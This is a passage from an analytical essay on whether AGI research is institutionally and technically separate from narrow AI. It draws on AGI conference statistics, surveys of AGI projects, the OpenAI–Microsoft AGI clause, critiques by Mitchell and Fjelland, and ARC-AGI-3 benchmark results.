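The conference has grown since Freed spoke there. AGI-20 accepted 39 of 60 submissions. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the proceedings of AGI-25 in Reykjavik, contains 72 papers from 179 submissions, and *Artificial General Intelligence* (Iklé, Franz and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 papers from the 167 submitted to AGI-26 in San Francisco. Attendance is harder to establish. According to the conference's website, more than 500 people take part each year, in person and online, but the society's press release gives "over 1,000" for the whole series since 2008. If the total is close to 1,000, either the same people return every year or the press release leaves out most of the online audience.

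The papers are still mostly about the community's own concerns. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the titles in the first of the two AGI-25 volumes under *18th AGI 2025* and the rest in a companion entry. Of the 72 titles, twelve mention consciousness, four mention large language models, and one more mentions transformers. Four refer to AIXI, universal AI or a related measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter devised, and two mention NARS.

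Counting titles gives only a minimum, because a paper can use a language model without naming it in the title. The titles also show different approaches to the technology. *Beating Transformers Using Synthetic Cognition* presents an alternative to it, and *The Role of LLMs in AGI* discusses where it belongs. A paper by Robert Wray, James Kirk and John Laird, in dblp's list for the second volume, applies "cognitive design patterns" to agents built on language models. Laird wrote a book on Soar, an older cognitive architecture, so ideas from cognitive architectures seem to be moving into mainstream machine learning here. Ideas were also moving in the other direction by 2020, when Goertzel and two co-authors used a transformer's probabilities to guide a symbolic system that learned grammar. Theirs was the only one of 39 titles that year to name this kind of model, compared with five of 72 in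 2025, so explicit attention to these models has increased from a very low level.

For 2026, the publisher describes a search for the "fundamental structure of AGI" and papers that would discard old assumptions about architecture, but does not mention language models. The themed sessions covered hybrids of neural and symbolic methods, active inference (an approach from neuroscience) and "practical proto-AGI systems". The announced speakers had closer ties to mainstream AI than the topics did, and included Alexander Lerchner from Google DeepMind and Marco Pavone from NVIDIA.

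The organisers no longer want AGI research to be isolated from the rest of AI. The society says one of the three themes of its conference series is a practical path from today's narrow AI to general intelligence. Before AGI-26, The AI Collective (2026), a network that claims more than 250,000 AI developers, founders and other practitioners, announced a partnership with the conference to bring AGI research closer to the tools that businesses use. Goertzel welcomed it and said that the push towards AGI was emerging from its "niche research world". He may overstate the change, since he was speaking in a press release. But he expects AGI researchers' innovations to improve practical AI projects, and those projects to enlarge AGI research in return. If either happens on any scale, it will be harder to argue that AGI research is technically separate from narrow AI, even if the conference keeps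 its name.

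## How machine-learning companies took up the goal of AGI

If AGI research is institutionally separate, the organisations that pursue it should differ from those that do the rest of AI. The AGI conference community is one place to look for them, but an organisation can try to build an AGI without attending its meetings. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, therefore tried to find every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), which Graham cites, found 72.

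### Two counts of AGI projects

Baum searched eight years of the AGI community's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, 11 technical surveys, two online lists of projects and the web. Fitzgerald and colleagues added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They recorded where each project was based, what it said its AGI was for, and whether it considered the dangers of AGI. A project counted as active if it had published anything in the previous three years, even a website update.

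Most of the increase from 45 projects to 72 comes from the wider search rather than from rapid growth. Of the 39 projects that were new to the 2020 survey, 24 had already been active in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore reconstructed the 2017 figures, using the same coding rules for both years. A project can appear under two types of institution or two goals.

| | Baum's 45 projects, recoded | 70 projects active in 2017 | 72 projects active in 2020 |
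|---|---|---|---|
| Academic institution | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Company with public shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Goal: benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Goal: advance knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Active on AGI safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| No position on safety found | 26 | 39 | 38 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, and they show AGI research moving from universities into companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the academic decline mainly to project leaders leaving, often for other work in AI. Itamar Arel, who had led a project at the University of Tennessee, went to two technology firms. Joscha Bach's project at Harvard became inactive, and he joined the AI Foundation. Such moves are slight evidence against a separation between AGI research and narrow AI, because they show people crossing between AGI projects and other AI jobs.

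Companies and universities gave different reasons for wanting AGI. Of the 45 corporate projects in 2020, 26 had a stated goal of benefiting humanity, while 12 of the 15 academic projects had a stated goal of advancing knowledge. Only three projects listed profit as a goal. The surveyors counted only explicit statements, so the profit figure probably reflects what companies publish more than what they want.

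In 2017, Baum found that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety. The 2020 figures only weakly support this. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45%) at least acknowledged safety concerns about AGI, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). If one more academic project had done so, the academic share would have been higher.

### What counts as an AGI project

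Fitzgerald and colleagues define AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and note that it need not be very advanced. They listed a project if it described its work as AGI, or if they judged that it was trying to build AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. However, a project that worked only on deep learning and related techniques had to identify itself explicitly as an attempt to build AGI.

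They used this rule because there were far too many deep-learning projects to examine one at a time, and because deep learning "would dominate the results" if all of them counted. They describe several changes to Baum's methods but none to this rule, so it presumably applied in 2017 too.

The rule demands more of deep learning than of any other approach. ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking developed at Carnegie Mellon University, could qualify because of the kind of system it was, whereas a deep-learning laboratory could qualify only through how it described itself. If two laboratories ran identical experiments, the list might include one and leave out the other. The surveyors had removed most of the deep learning before they started counting, so the resulting list is full of cognitive architectures, brain simulations and start-ups with unusual designs. It is therefore weak evidence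 that AGI research has methods of its own.

A looser rule that counted every deep-learning project as AGI research would have made the field look almost identical to mainstream machine learning. Fitzgerald and colleagues wanted to inform policymakers, and their rule is sensible for that purpose. But whether AGI research looks like a separate field in their list depends heavily on the rule.

Fitzgerald and colleagues listed DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, but left out Google Brain, another of the company's AI laboratories, because it concentrated on narrow AI. They noted, however, that Google Brain had done some AGI work with DeepMind. Their line between AGI research and narrow AI therefore separated two teams with the same owner, and in 2023 Google merged those teams into a single laboratory, Google DeepMind.

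Even with this rule, the 2020 list includes projects at Microsoft, Facebook, Uber and the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent. Counting projects also gives a hobbyist the same weight as a large laboratory. Of the 72 projects, 53 were in the two smallest size classes, with roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer, while the largest had more than 100. If the four largest projects had exactly 100 staff each, and every other project had the middle number for its size class, those four would employ over a third of the staff across all 72. Two of the four were DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other two were brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne.

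Fitzgerald and colleagues also found connections between the small projects and the rest of AI. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, was on leave at DeepMind. Several academic projects had funding from DARPA or the Office of Naval Research, American military agencies that also fund a lot of ordinary AI research. Soar, a cognitive architecture from the University of Michigan, had a spin-off company that advertised military applications.

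### From "pre-AGI technologies" to products

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when talk of general AI could still damage a researcher's reputation. Google bought the company four years later. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, quotes Hassabis as saying that "part of the agreement" was that DeepMind would push forward research into general AI. Google, one of the world's largest users of machine learning, thus knowingly took on a laboratory whose aim was AGI. At first, DeepMind's best-known systems, such as AlphaGo, were not products sold to customers.

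In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and promised to ensure that such systems would benefit everyone. Aguirre notes that the company rewrote this mission in later documents and now intends to "build" an AGI that is safe and benefits everyone. The 2018 wording would have allowed another organisation to build it.

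The charter did not explain how OpenAI would pay for the computing power it needed. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the company's explanation from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in it. OpenAI wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

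In 2019, OpenAI still regarded products as a distraction from AGI. But the phrase "pre-AGI technologies" implies that whatever Microsoft sold would be an early version of AGI, rather than an unrelated product that paid for the research.

OpenAI soon gave up its reluctance to sell products. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT to the public, running on the same series of language models that the company was developing on its way to AGI. By then the product and the research had clearly merged, though no single document marks when. An engineer who improved the model was improving a tool that people used for homework and office letters and, in the company's view, also bringing AGI closer.

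Baum had already coined the term "AGI profit-R&D synergy" for this situation, in which long-term AGI research brings in short-term profits. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw only hints of it in 2020, but they thought it could determine how much AGI research companies did and how willingly those companies would accept restrictive regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) reported that technology companies in the United States and China had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, chips and staff since ChatGPT's release, and that AGI was increasingly their stated goal. An idea once dismissed as fringe had become a "rallying cry" for the leading laboratories.

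A company's claim to be pursuing AGI can be mere advertising. Fitzgerald and colleagues set aside 39 projects that claimed to work on AGI, or something close to it, but showed little sign of doing so, and suspected that some used the term to attract attention. A large company that needs investors has a similar motive. OpenAI's statements deserve more weight than most because it announced its aim before it had much to sell and signed a contract under which the arrival of AGI would have changed who could use its technology.

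### A contract that had to define AGI

Under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Both companies therefore needed a way to tell when that had happened. Willison points out that the charter's definition was not concrete enough. It does not specify how to measure "most economically valuable work" or who would measure it.

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an unpublished 2023 agreement that used profit as the test for AGI. According to a summary of the report quoted by Willison, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The systems only had to be able to earn this money, so the companies could still have argued over forecasts.

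This definition of intelligence is strange because a machine that could prove any theorem would not meet it if nobody would pay for the machine, while a collection of unremarkable but popular office tools might. The definition also ties AGI closely to ordinary business, since a company can't pursue AGI in a laboratory unconnected to its products if the evidence for AGI is what customers will pay.

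In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Until AGI arrived, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Microsoft's Azure would remain the only cloud service to offer developers direct access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed.

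Two months later they appear to have dropped both. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical terms on 27 April, which give Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. This is an inference, because the published terms never mention AGI and the phrase covers only the payments, but it is reasonable, since the licence now has a fixed end date too.

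*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported a further revision in July, but the April terms had already ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, so this may be the same change reported late. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that the rewritten deal also leaves Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI.

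The companies said they dropped the clause because they wanted a simpler and more predictable agreement. A payment schedule that depends on a disputed concept is neither simple nor predictable. Their explanation did not mention any difficulty in telling where their products ended and AGI began. The published terms, including the licence, now apply to OpenAI's next model in the same way whether or not it is an AGI.

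### The companies in late 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey of AGI projects since 2020. The closest substitute is Aguirre's list of companies that have explicitly said they intend to build AGI or superintelligence. It includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and names a current model for each. The models, such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0, date the list to about early 2025 and were also commercial products.

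Aguirre remarks that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". Anyone repeating the survey under the old rule would have to decide whether a deep-learning company that avoids the term had still identified itself as an AGI project. The 2020 surveyors did not insist on the exact term, so they would probably have included Anthropic, but their decision would have depended on how they read Amodei's essays and interviews, not on what Anthropic's engineers did.

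By the end of 2026 OpenAI was writing more about superintelligence than about AGI. On 30 November Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and say that AI already helps with scientific discovery, new businesses and defence against cyberattacks. They present superintelligence as a later stage of the same development.

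Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI also proposes that AI laboratories agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold. OpenAI's aim has therefore become conditional, since it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be or who would check that laboratories respected it.

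The measure that OpenAI wants to use is the part of the proposal that reveals most about whether AGI research is separate from narrow AI. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so a lower score is better. To calculate it, a tester takes the probability the model gave to each word that came next, finds the geometric mean of these probabilities, and divides 1 by the result. If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among four words.

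Perplexity is a standard measure for ordinary language models, and the developer of a program that completes text messages could use it. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ" that it has, which may be too generous. Since OpenAI proposes to measure the approach of superintelligence this way, it evidently regards its future systems as continuous with the language models it already sells.

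Two days after the post, OpenAI announced a deal to sell its most capable models through a competitor, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Grok Build, formerly called Cursor, is a programming tool owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has absorbed his AI company xAI. OpenAI had planned to withdraw its models because it was not confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of use. Developers and businesses can now use the GPT-6 models there, including Astra. Programmers can therefore use the model that Brockman thought people might one day associate with the creation of AGI for ordinary work, such as writing a hotel's booking system.

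### Most AI work has other aims

Not everyone in AI is now trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most AI research and development dealt with narrow AI, and their results fit this. They found too many deep-learning projects to survey, but a manageable number once they included only those that explicitly declared AGI as a goal. They also searched carefully for AGI projects at seven large companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter) and found none. This evidence is now dated, as Amazon, for example, has since set up a team with AGI in its name.

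More recent evidence is limited, partly because "aim" can mean several things. Brooks believed that most AI researchers were ultimately interested in human-level intelligence, whatever they worked on from day to day. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports on a survey of the AI community led by the researcher Francesca Rossi. But a researcher can be cautiously optimistic about AGI while working only on a program that finds fractures in X-rays. Institutional separation depends more on researchers' jobs than on their hopes, and no one seems to have counted how many AI jobs involve AGI. Most very likely don't, if only because so many hospitals, banks, factories and government departments use AI for particular tasks.

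This may be a majority of the people but not of the money. The investment Bloomberg Government describes went into increasingly sophisticated general models, and the companies behind them talk about AGI. A few employers with very large budgets can have more influence over a field than their share of its workforce suggests.

For a long time, AGI developers mostly depended on the wider field rather than the reverse. They needed its methods, chips and trained graduates, while a team that sorted X-rays needed nothing from an AGI project. Drug development similarly depends on chemistry, though most chemists don't develop drugs. The sale of general-purpose models has made the dependence more mutual. A small firm with no interest in AGI may build its whole product on a model from OpenAI, so a change in OpenAI's plans could put it out of business. Cursor came close to losing OpenAI's models in November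 2026.

AGI research is therefore still separate from narrow AI mainly in its aims. A few companies say they want to build AGI or something beyond it, while most other organisations that use or develop AI do not. The older AGI community also still exists. Wang considers it recognisably distinct from mainstream AI and machine learning, although its members have yet to agree on a common objective or technology. These differences are large enough for someone to study AGI developers as a group, or to write rules that apply only to them.

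Graham needs a stronger separation than this. He worried that people who write about AGI might really be writing about AI in general, and to set that worry aside he has to show that AGI developers are doing something different from ordinary AI. The evidence from the companies supports only the claim that most people who do ordinary AI are not developing AGI. AGI research is remote from the X-ray team's work, so "siloed" is a fair description from their position. But an OpenAI engineer who makes Astra more reliable is working on both a commercial product and the company's route to superintelligence.

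## Whether progress in narrow AI is progress towards AGI

An engineer who makes Astra more reliable brings AGI closer only if improving products leads to AGI. OpenAI believes it does, but it could be wrong. If so, AGI research and narrow AI would still be technically separate, even inside one company. Several critics of AI have argued for something like this, and evidence can support or weaken their case.

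### The first-step fallacy

Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes four assumptions that lead people to expect human-level AI too soon. One is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop that Mitchell opened, explains this as the idea that progress in one domain of AI is ultimately progress towards AI that works across domains. Mitchell gives the examples of the chess computer Deep Blue, the quiz program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which admirers presented as a first step towards something much larger.

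The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose arguments Fjelland revives, called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI has been advancing slowly along a continuum since the first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

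A monkey that climbs a tree gets a few metres closer to the moon. Calling that progress towards a moon landing is absurd because trees run out, and because knowing how to climb them doesn't help anyone build a rocket. Similarly, to show that narrow AI and AGI are technically separate, a critic would have to show both that existing methods will meet an obstacle they cannot get past and that whatever does get past it will use nothing learned from them.

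Dreyfus and Mitchell see common sense as the obstacle. For Mitchell, this includes the basic knowledge infants have of space, time, causes, objects and other living things, as well as the ability to form general concepts and draw analogies. In 2021 she wrote that no one knew how to give a machine such knowledge.

There was good evidence of an obstacle between narrow AI and AGI. The expert systems of the 1980s, which followed rules written by specialists, broke down in new situations because the specialists had relied on common sense that they never wrote down. Deep-learning systems often learned shortcuts. Fjelland describes a program that distinguished huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy, but its developers discovered that it was detecting the snow in the wolf pictures. A higher score would not have made the program better at recognising animals, let alone more generally intelligent.

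It is much harder to show that the eventual solution will use nothing from existing methods. Propeller aircraft could not break the sound barrier in level flight, but the engineers who built jets used much of what they had learned about wings from propeller aircraft. Mitchell doesn't argue that AGI research would have to start afresh. Pointing out the first-step fallacy also doesn't prove the opposite conclusion, because early success, though weak evidence that a method leads to AGI, is not evidence that it doesn't.

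These arguments for a technical separation would be weaker if a technique devised for a narrow task turned out to be important for much broader systems, or if a system built with mainstream methods could handle unfamiliar tasks that require the basic knowledge on Mitchell's list.

### Fjelland on causes and bodies

A more specific obstacle, Fjelland argues, is that machine learning finds correlations, whereas human-like intelligence needs knowledge of causes. If A is correlated with B, then B is correlated with A, but causation runs in only one direction. Petrol prices have risen as Fjelland has grown older, but neither caused the other.

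Finding out whether one thing causes another usually requires changing the first and seeing what happens to the second. Fjelland's example is the London cholera epidemic of around 1850. The physician John Snow noticed 315 deaths per 10,000 households among customers of a company that took its water from a polluted part of the Thames, compared with 37 among a rival company's customers. These figures suggested that polluted water was the cause, and in Fjelland's account the epidemic ended after Snow sealed a pump he suspected.

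The argument has three premises:

1. Human-like intelligence requires causal knowledge.
2. Acquiring causal knowledge requires intervening in the world.
3. Computers cannot intervene in the world, because they have no bodies and are not in it.

A machine that worked out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it would count against the third premise. But Fjelland uses "world" to mean more than a place where one can move objects around. He borrows a story from the writer Theodore Roszak about a skilled psychiatrist whose patients all get worse despite his efforts. His office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp, and his patients are prisoners there. Someone who did not know where they were could not explain their distress, however much they knew about the patients' brain chemistry. Fjelland thinks people can understand such a situation, at least partly, because they have bodies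 and grow up in a human culture.

It is hard to say what result could count against this broader claim. If a chatbot correctly explained why the psychiatrist was failing, Fjelland could reply that it was recombining the words of people who do live in the world. But if no behaviour could refute his claim, then it is no longer about what machines can do, whereas most definitions of AGI are.

In 2020 Fjelland offered evidence from the behaviour of chatbots. At a 2008 chatbot competition, a judge asked, "If we take each other's hand, whose hand am I holding then?" The program replied with a remark about eternity. It also could not say what is wrong with the sentence "The four capital cities of England are three, Manchester and Liverpool." When Fjelland later put a question similar to the first to Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the competition five times, it answered correctly and called the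 question dumb, but could not explain why, which Fjelland said any child could have done.

Today's leading chatbots can answer both questions and explain what is odd about them. Fjelland also doubted that DeepMind's success at Go would carry over to harder problems, and he cited the company's losses, which grew from $154 million in 2016 to $572 million in 2018. DeepMind has since built programs that predict protein structures, which removes at least part of that doubt.

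Fjelland's philosophical argument still stands, because a chatbot can explain a handshake without ever having experienced one. But he had presented these failures as signs that lacking a body makes a difference anyone can notice in conversation. Without that evidence, his argument depends much more on whether readers accept his account of understanding.

Even if Fjelland is right, his argument does little to support the view that AGI research is a separate field with its own progress. If AGI is impossible in principle, neither advances in narrow AI nor the work presented at the AGI conference is progress towards it.

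### How one method produces many abilities

The best evidence against technical separation comes from the way companies now build general-purpose models. The process has four main stages:

1. **Pretraining.** Developers collect an enormous amount of text and feed it to a transformer. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training makes the word that really came next more probable. After "she dropped an ice cube into the hot tea and it", the word is likely to be "melted". A model that has captured something about heat will predict such words better.
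2. **Scaling.** Developers repeat this with larger models, more text and more computing power.
3. **Further training.** They train the model to follow instructions and to solve problems with answers that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model produces a chain of reasoning, a program checks the result, and the training procedure makes successful reasoning more likely in future.
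4. **Use.** People give the same model different tasks by describing them in ordinary language. On a hard task, the model can generate more reasoning before it answers.

Developers can pretrain a model without choosing its final tasks. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, benchmark scores kept rising as developers added data and computing power without further changing the model's basic design. The foundation describes this scaling as the dominant approach to AGI research from 2019 to 2024.

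Much of the process came from research on narrow problems. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Further training often uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods also used to train AlphaGo. AlphaGo learned from 150,000 games between competent players and then by playing against earlier versions of itself. A program can check who won a game of Go, much as it can check the answer to a sum.

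Mitchell recalls that machine-learning researchers in the 1990s and 2000s aimed at specific tasks and often distinguished their work from AI, which had a poor reputation at the time. Yet the leading companies now pursue AGI with the methods their field produced. This is strong evidence that AGI research is not technically separate from narrow AI, since techniques devised for limited tasks later improved systems with far wider abilities.

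Some narrow work contributed much less. IBM's engineers programmed Deep Blue to evaluate vast numbers of chess positions, and the chess knowledge they built into it was of little use for anything else. Mitchell's criticism therefore fits Deep Blue better than GPT-3, which was a predecessor of the models OpenAI now sells.

The latest of these models show how wide the range of tasks has become. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes tests of Astra's November version on spreadsheets, legal documents, and projects in finance and design. According to OpenAI, it answered 62.5% of a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts. A version configured for lawyers did better on legal work than the general model, so specialisation still helps, although in this case the narrow product was built from the general one.

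A sceptic can reply that this breadth is only a large collection of narrow skills. *ARC-AGI-3* makes a version of this argument, reporting that reasoning models can automate work in a domain if they have enough knowledge of it and a program can check exactly whether an answer is correct. It describes the models as still tied to task-specific training, although they now learn how to reason about each kind of task instead of memorising answers. To make a model good at tax law, a company would have to collect material on tax and build a way to check the model's work. People can reason about a subject with much less knowledge of it than these models need.

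Whether progress in narrow AI is progress towards AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means being able to do most intellectual tasks, every additional skill is progress. The ARC Prize Foundation instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, a model could master many professions through expensive training and be no closer to AGI. Measuring progress under this definition requires testing models on tasks that nobody prepared them for.

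### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest benchmark, consists of small games with no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

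The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and can collide, or that some of them pursue goals. This is close to the infant knowledge that Mitchell said machines lacked, so the benchmark is a reasonable test of her argument.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, not counting any reasoning between actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is 20, a program that finds the solution by chance after 2,000 actions has completed the level but learned very inefficiently.

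*ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's unpublished games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% under the same conditions.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games, and this figure spread most widely. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and what information it keeps from one request to the next. A single game takes many requests, so memory matters a lot.

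With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed. With it, Astra also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier requests, and the software condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect in July. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved anything beyond the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once OpenAI turned on the settings that retain reasoning and condense conversations. For Astra, these features mattered more than extra reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result on the Standard one. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000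 compared with $26,000.

The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because the Standard harness gives them all the same interface. The higher figure measures what Astra can do together with software designed for it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions.

### What the scores do to the arguments

A player without instructions can learn a game's rules only by acting and watching what changes, which is intervention on a very small scale. ARC Prize says the benchmark required AI systems to build causal models of the games efficiently, and that Astra meets this requirement. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. So the claim that computers cannot learn about causes by acting looks false now, at least for simple environments.

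Fjelland's broader claim is largely unaffected. ARC-AGI-3 games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Fjelland had already accepted that computers can handle tacit knowledge in what he calls the idealised "world of science", as AlphaGo did. The games belong to that world, and they involve nothing like knowing what it means to be a patient in Buchenwald.

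The result is harder to reconcile with the view that mainstream AI cannot make progress on common sense, and it also suggests that commercial work contributes to broader abilities. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs while it played. Astra first wrote a program to find its way around a maze game with guards, then wrote others to deal with combat and moving patrols. Programming is one of the main things OpenAI's customers pay for, and it helped Astra with a game whose rules nobody had explained. ARC Prize cautions that this test is not comparable with the human one, because the human players did not have these tools.

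The improvement may be less general than it appears, for two reasons. The first is that OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games. There is no evidence that it did, but the foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' number codes for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned them. If Astra had practised on thousands of similar games, its score would be weaker evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar tasks.

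Astra's other results were also uneven. TNW reports that Astra scored no higher than the model it replaced on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which has since revised the index. Astra did worse than its predecessor on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. A model can improve enormously at learning new games without improving at everything else.

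ARC Prize calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that anyone had achieved AGI. Its next benchmarks may test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves.

### Enough for AGI, or only useful for it

Many experts doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, cites a survey of 475 AI researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

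That result is about whether current approaches will be sufficient. Respondents could have answered "unlikely" because they thought AGI would need one more major invention on top of today's models, or because they thought researchers would have to start again from nothing. Only the second view would support technical separation, and the 76% figure doesn't show how many respondents held it. The survey also predates Astra's release by about a year and a half, so researchers might answer differently now.

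The history of the foundation's first benchmark shows why the distinction matters. ARC-AGI-1, introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, pretraining on more text barely helped models solve them, so people who said that scaling alone would not be enough were right in this case. Models started to do well after developers added reasoning at the time of use, which OpenAI first demonstrated with its o1 and o3 systems. But these systems were still built on pretrained language models, so pretraining was part of the solution even though it was insufficient on its own.

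The monkey comparison better fits another approach to the same puzzles. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Similar programs dominated for the next three years, until deep learning overtook them. Researchers may have learned something about the puzzles from these programs, but the later general-purpose systems were not developed from them.

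Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, also seems to doubt that present systems are sufficient, though he accepts that they have made progress. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 impressive but no proof of AGI. Marcus expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He says the key question is how robust its abilities are, and complains that outsiders know little about how it works. But he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and he feels vindicated because Astra creates and uses them. If he is right about their importance, a mainstream commercial product has acquired something that general intelligence needs.

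Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, does not expect language models to lead to human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn how the physical world behaves and to plan with that knowledge. But the systems he proposes are, like language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of data. If his approach succeeded, several decades of machine-learning research would have contributed to AGI, even if language models had not.

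One can reject technical separation by showing that mainstream methods contribute to AGI, without predicting that they will be enough to achieve it. This makes the position much easier to defend, but it can become trivial if the standard for a contribution is too low. Salvaggio complains that AGI is so poorly specified that people can present nearly anything as a step towards it, which is the first-step fallacy again. A convincing claim should name the technique and the broader ability it improved. The transformer easily meets this standard, unlike Deep Blue's knowledge of chess.

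The systems that have come closest to general ability so far were built with mainstream machine learning. AGI might still come from a design that uses almost none of it, perhaps a descendant of one of the AGI community's own architectures. In that case, the critics would have been right that narrow AI and AGI do not lie on a continuum.

Whether work on narrow AI is also progress towards AGI can vary even within a single team. If the developers of an X-ray program label another 10,000 images of fractures, they improve their own program and probably nothing else. But if they discover how to train a neural network with half as many examples and publish the method, OpenAI can try it on its next model.

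## How far the ethical literatures are divided in practice

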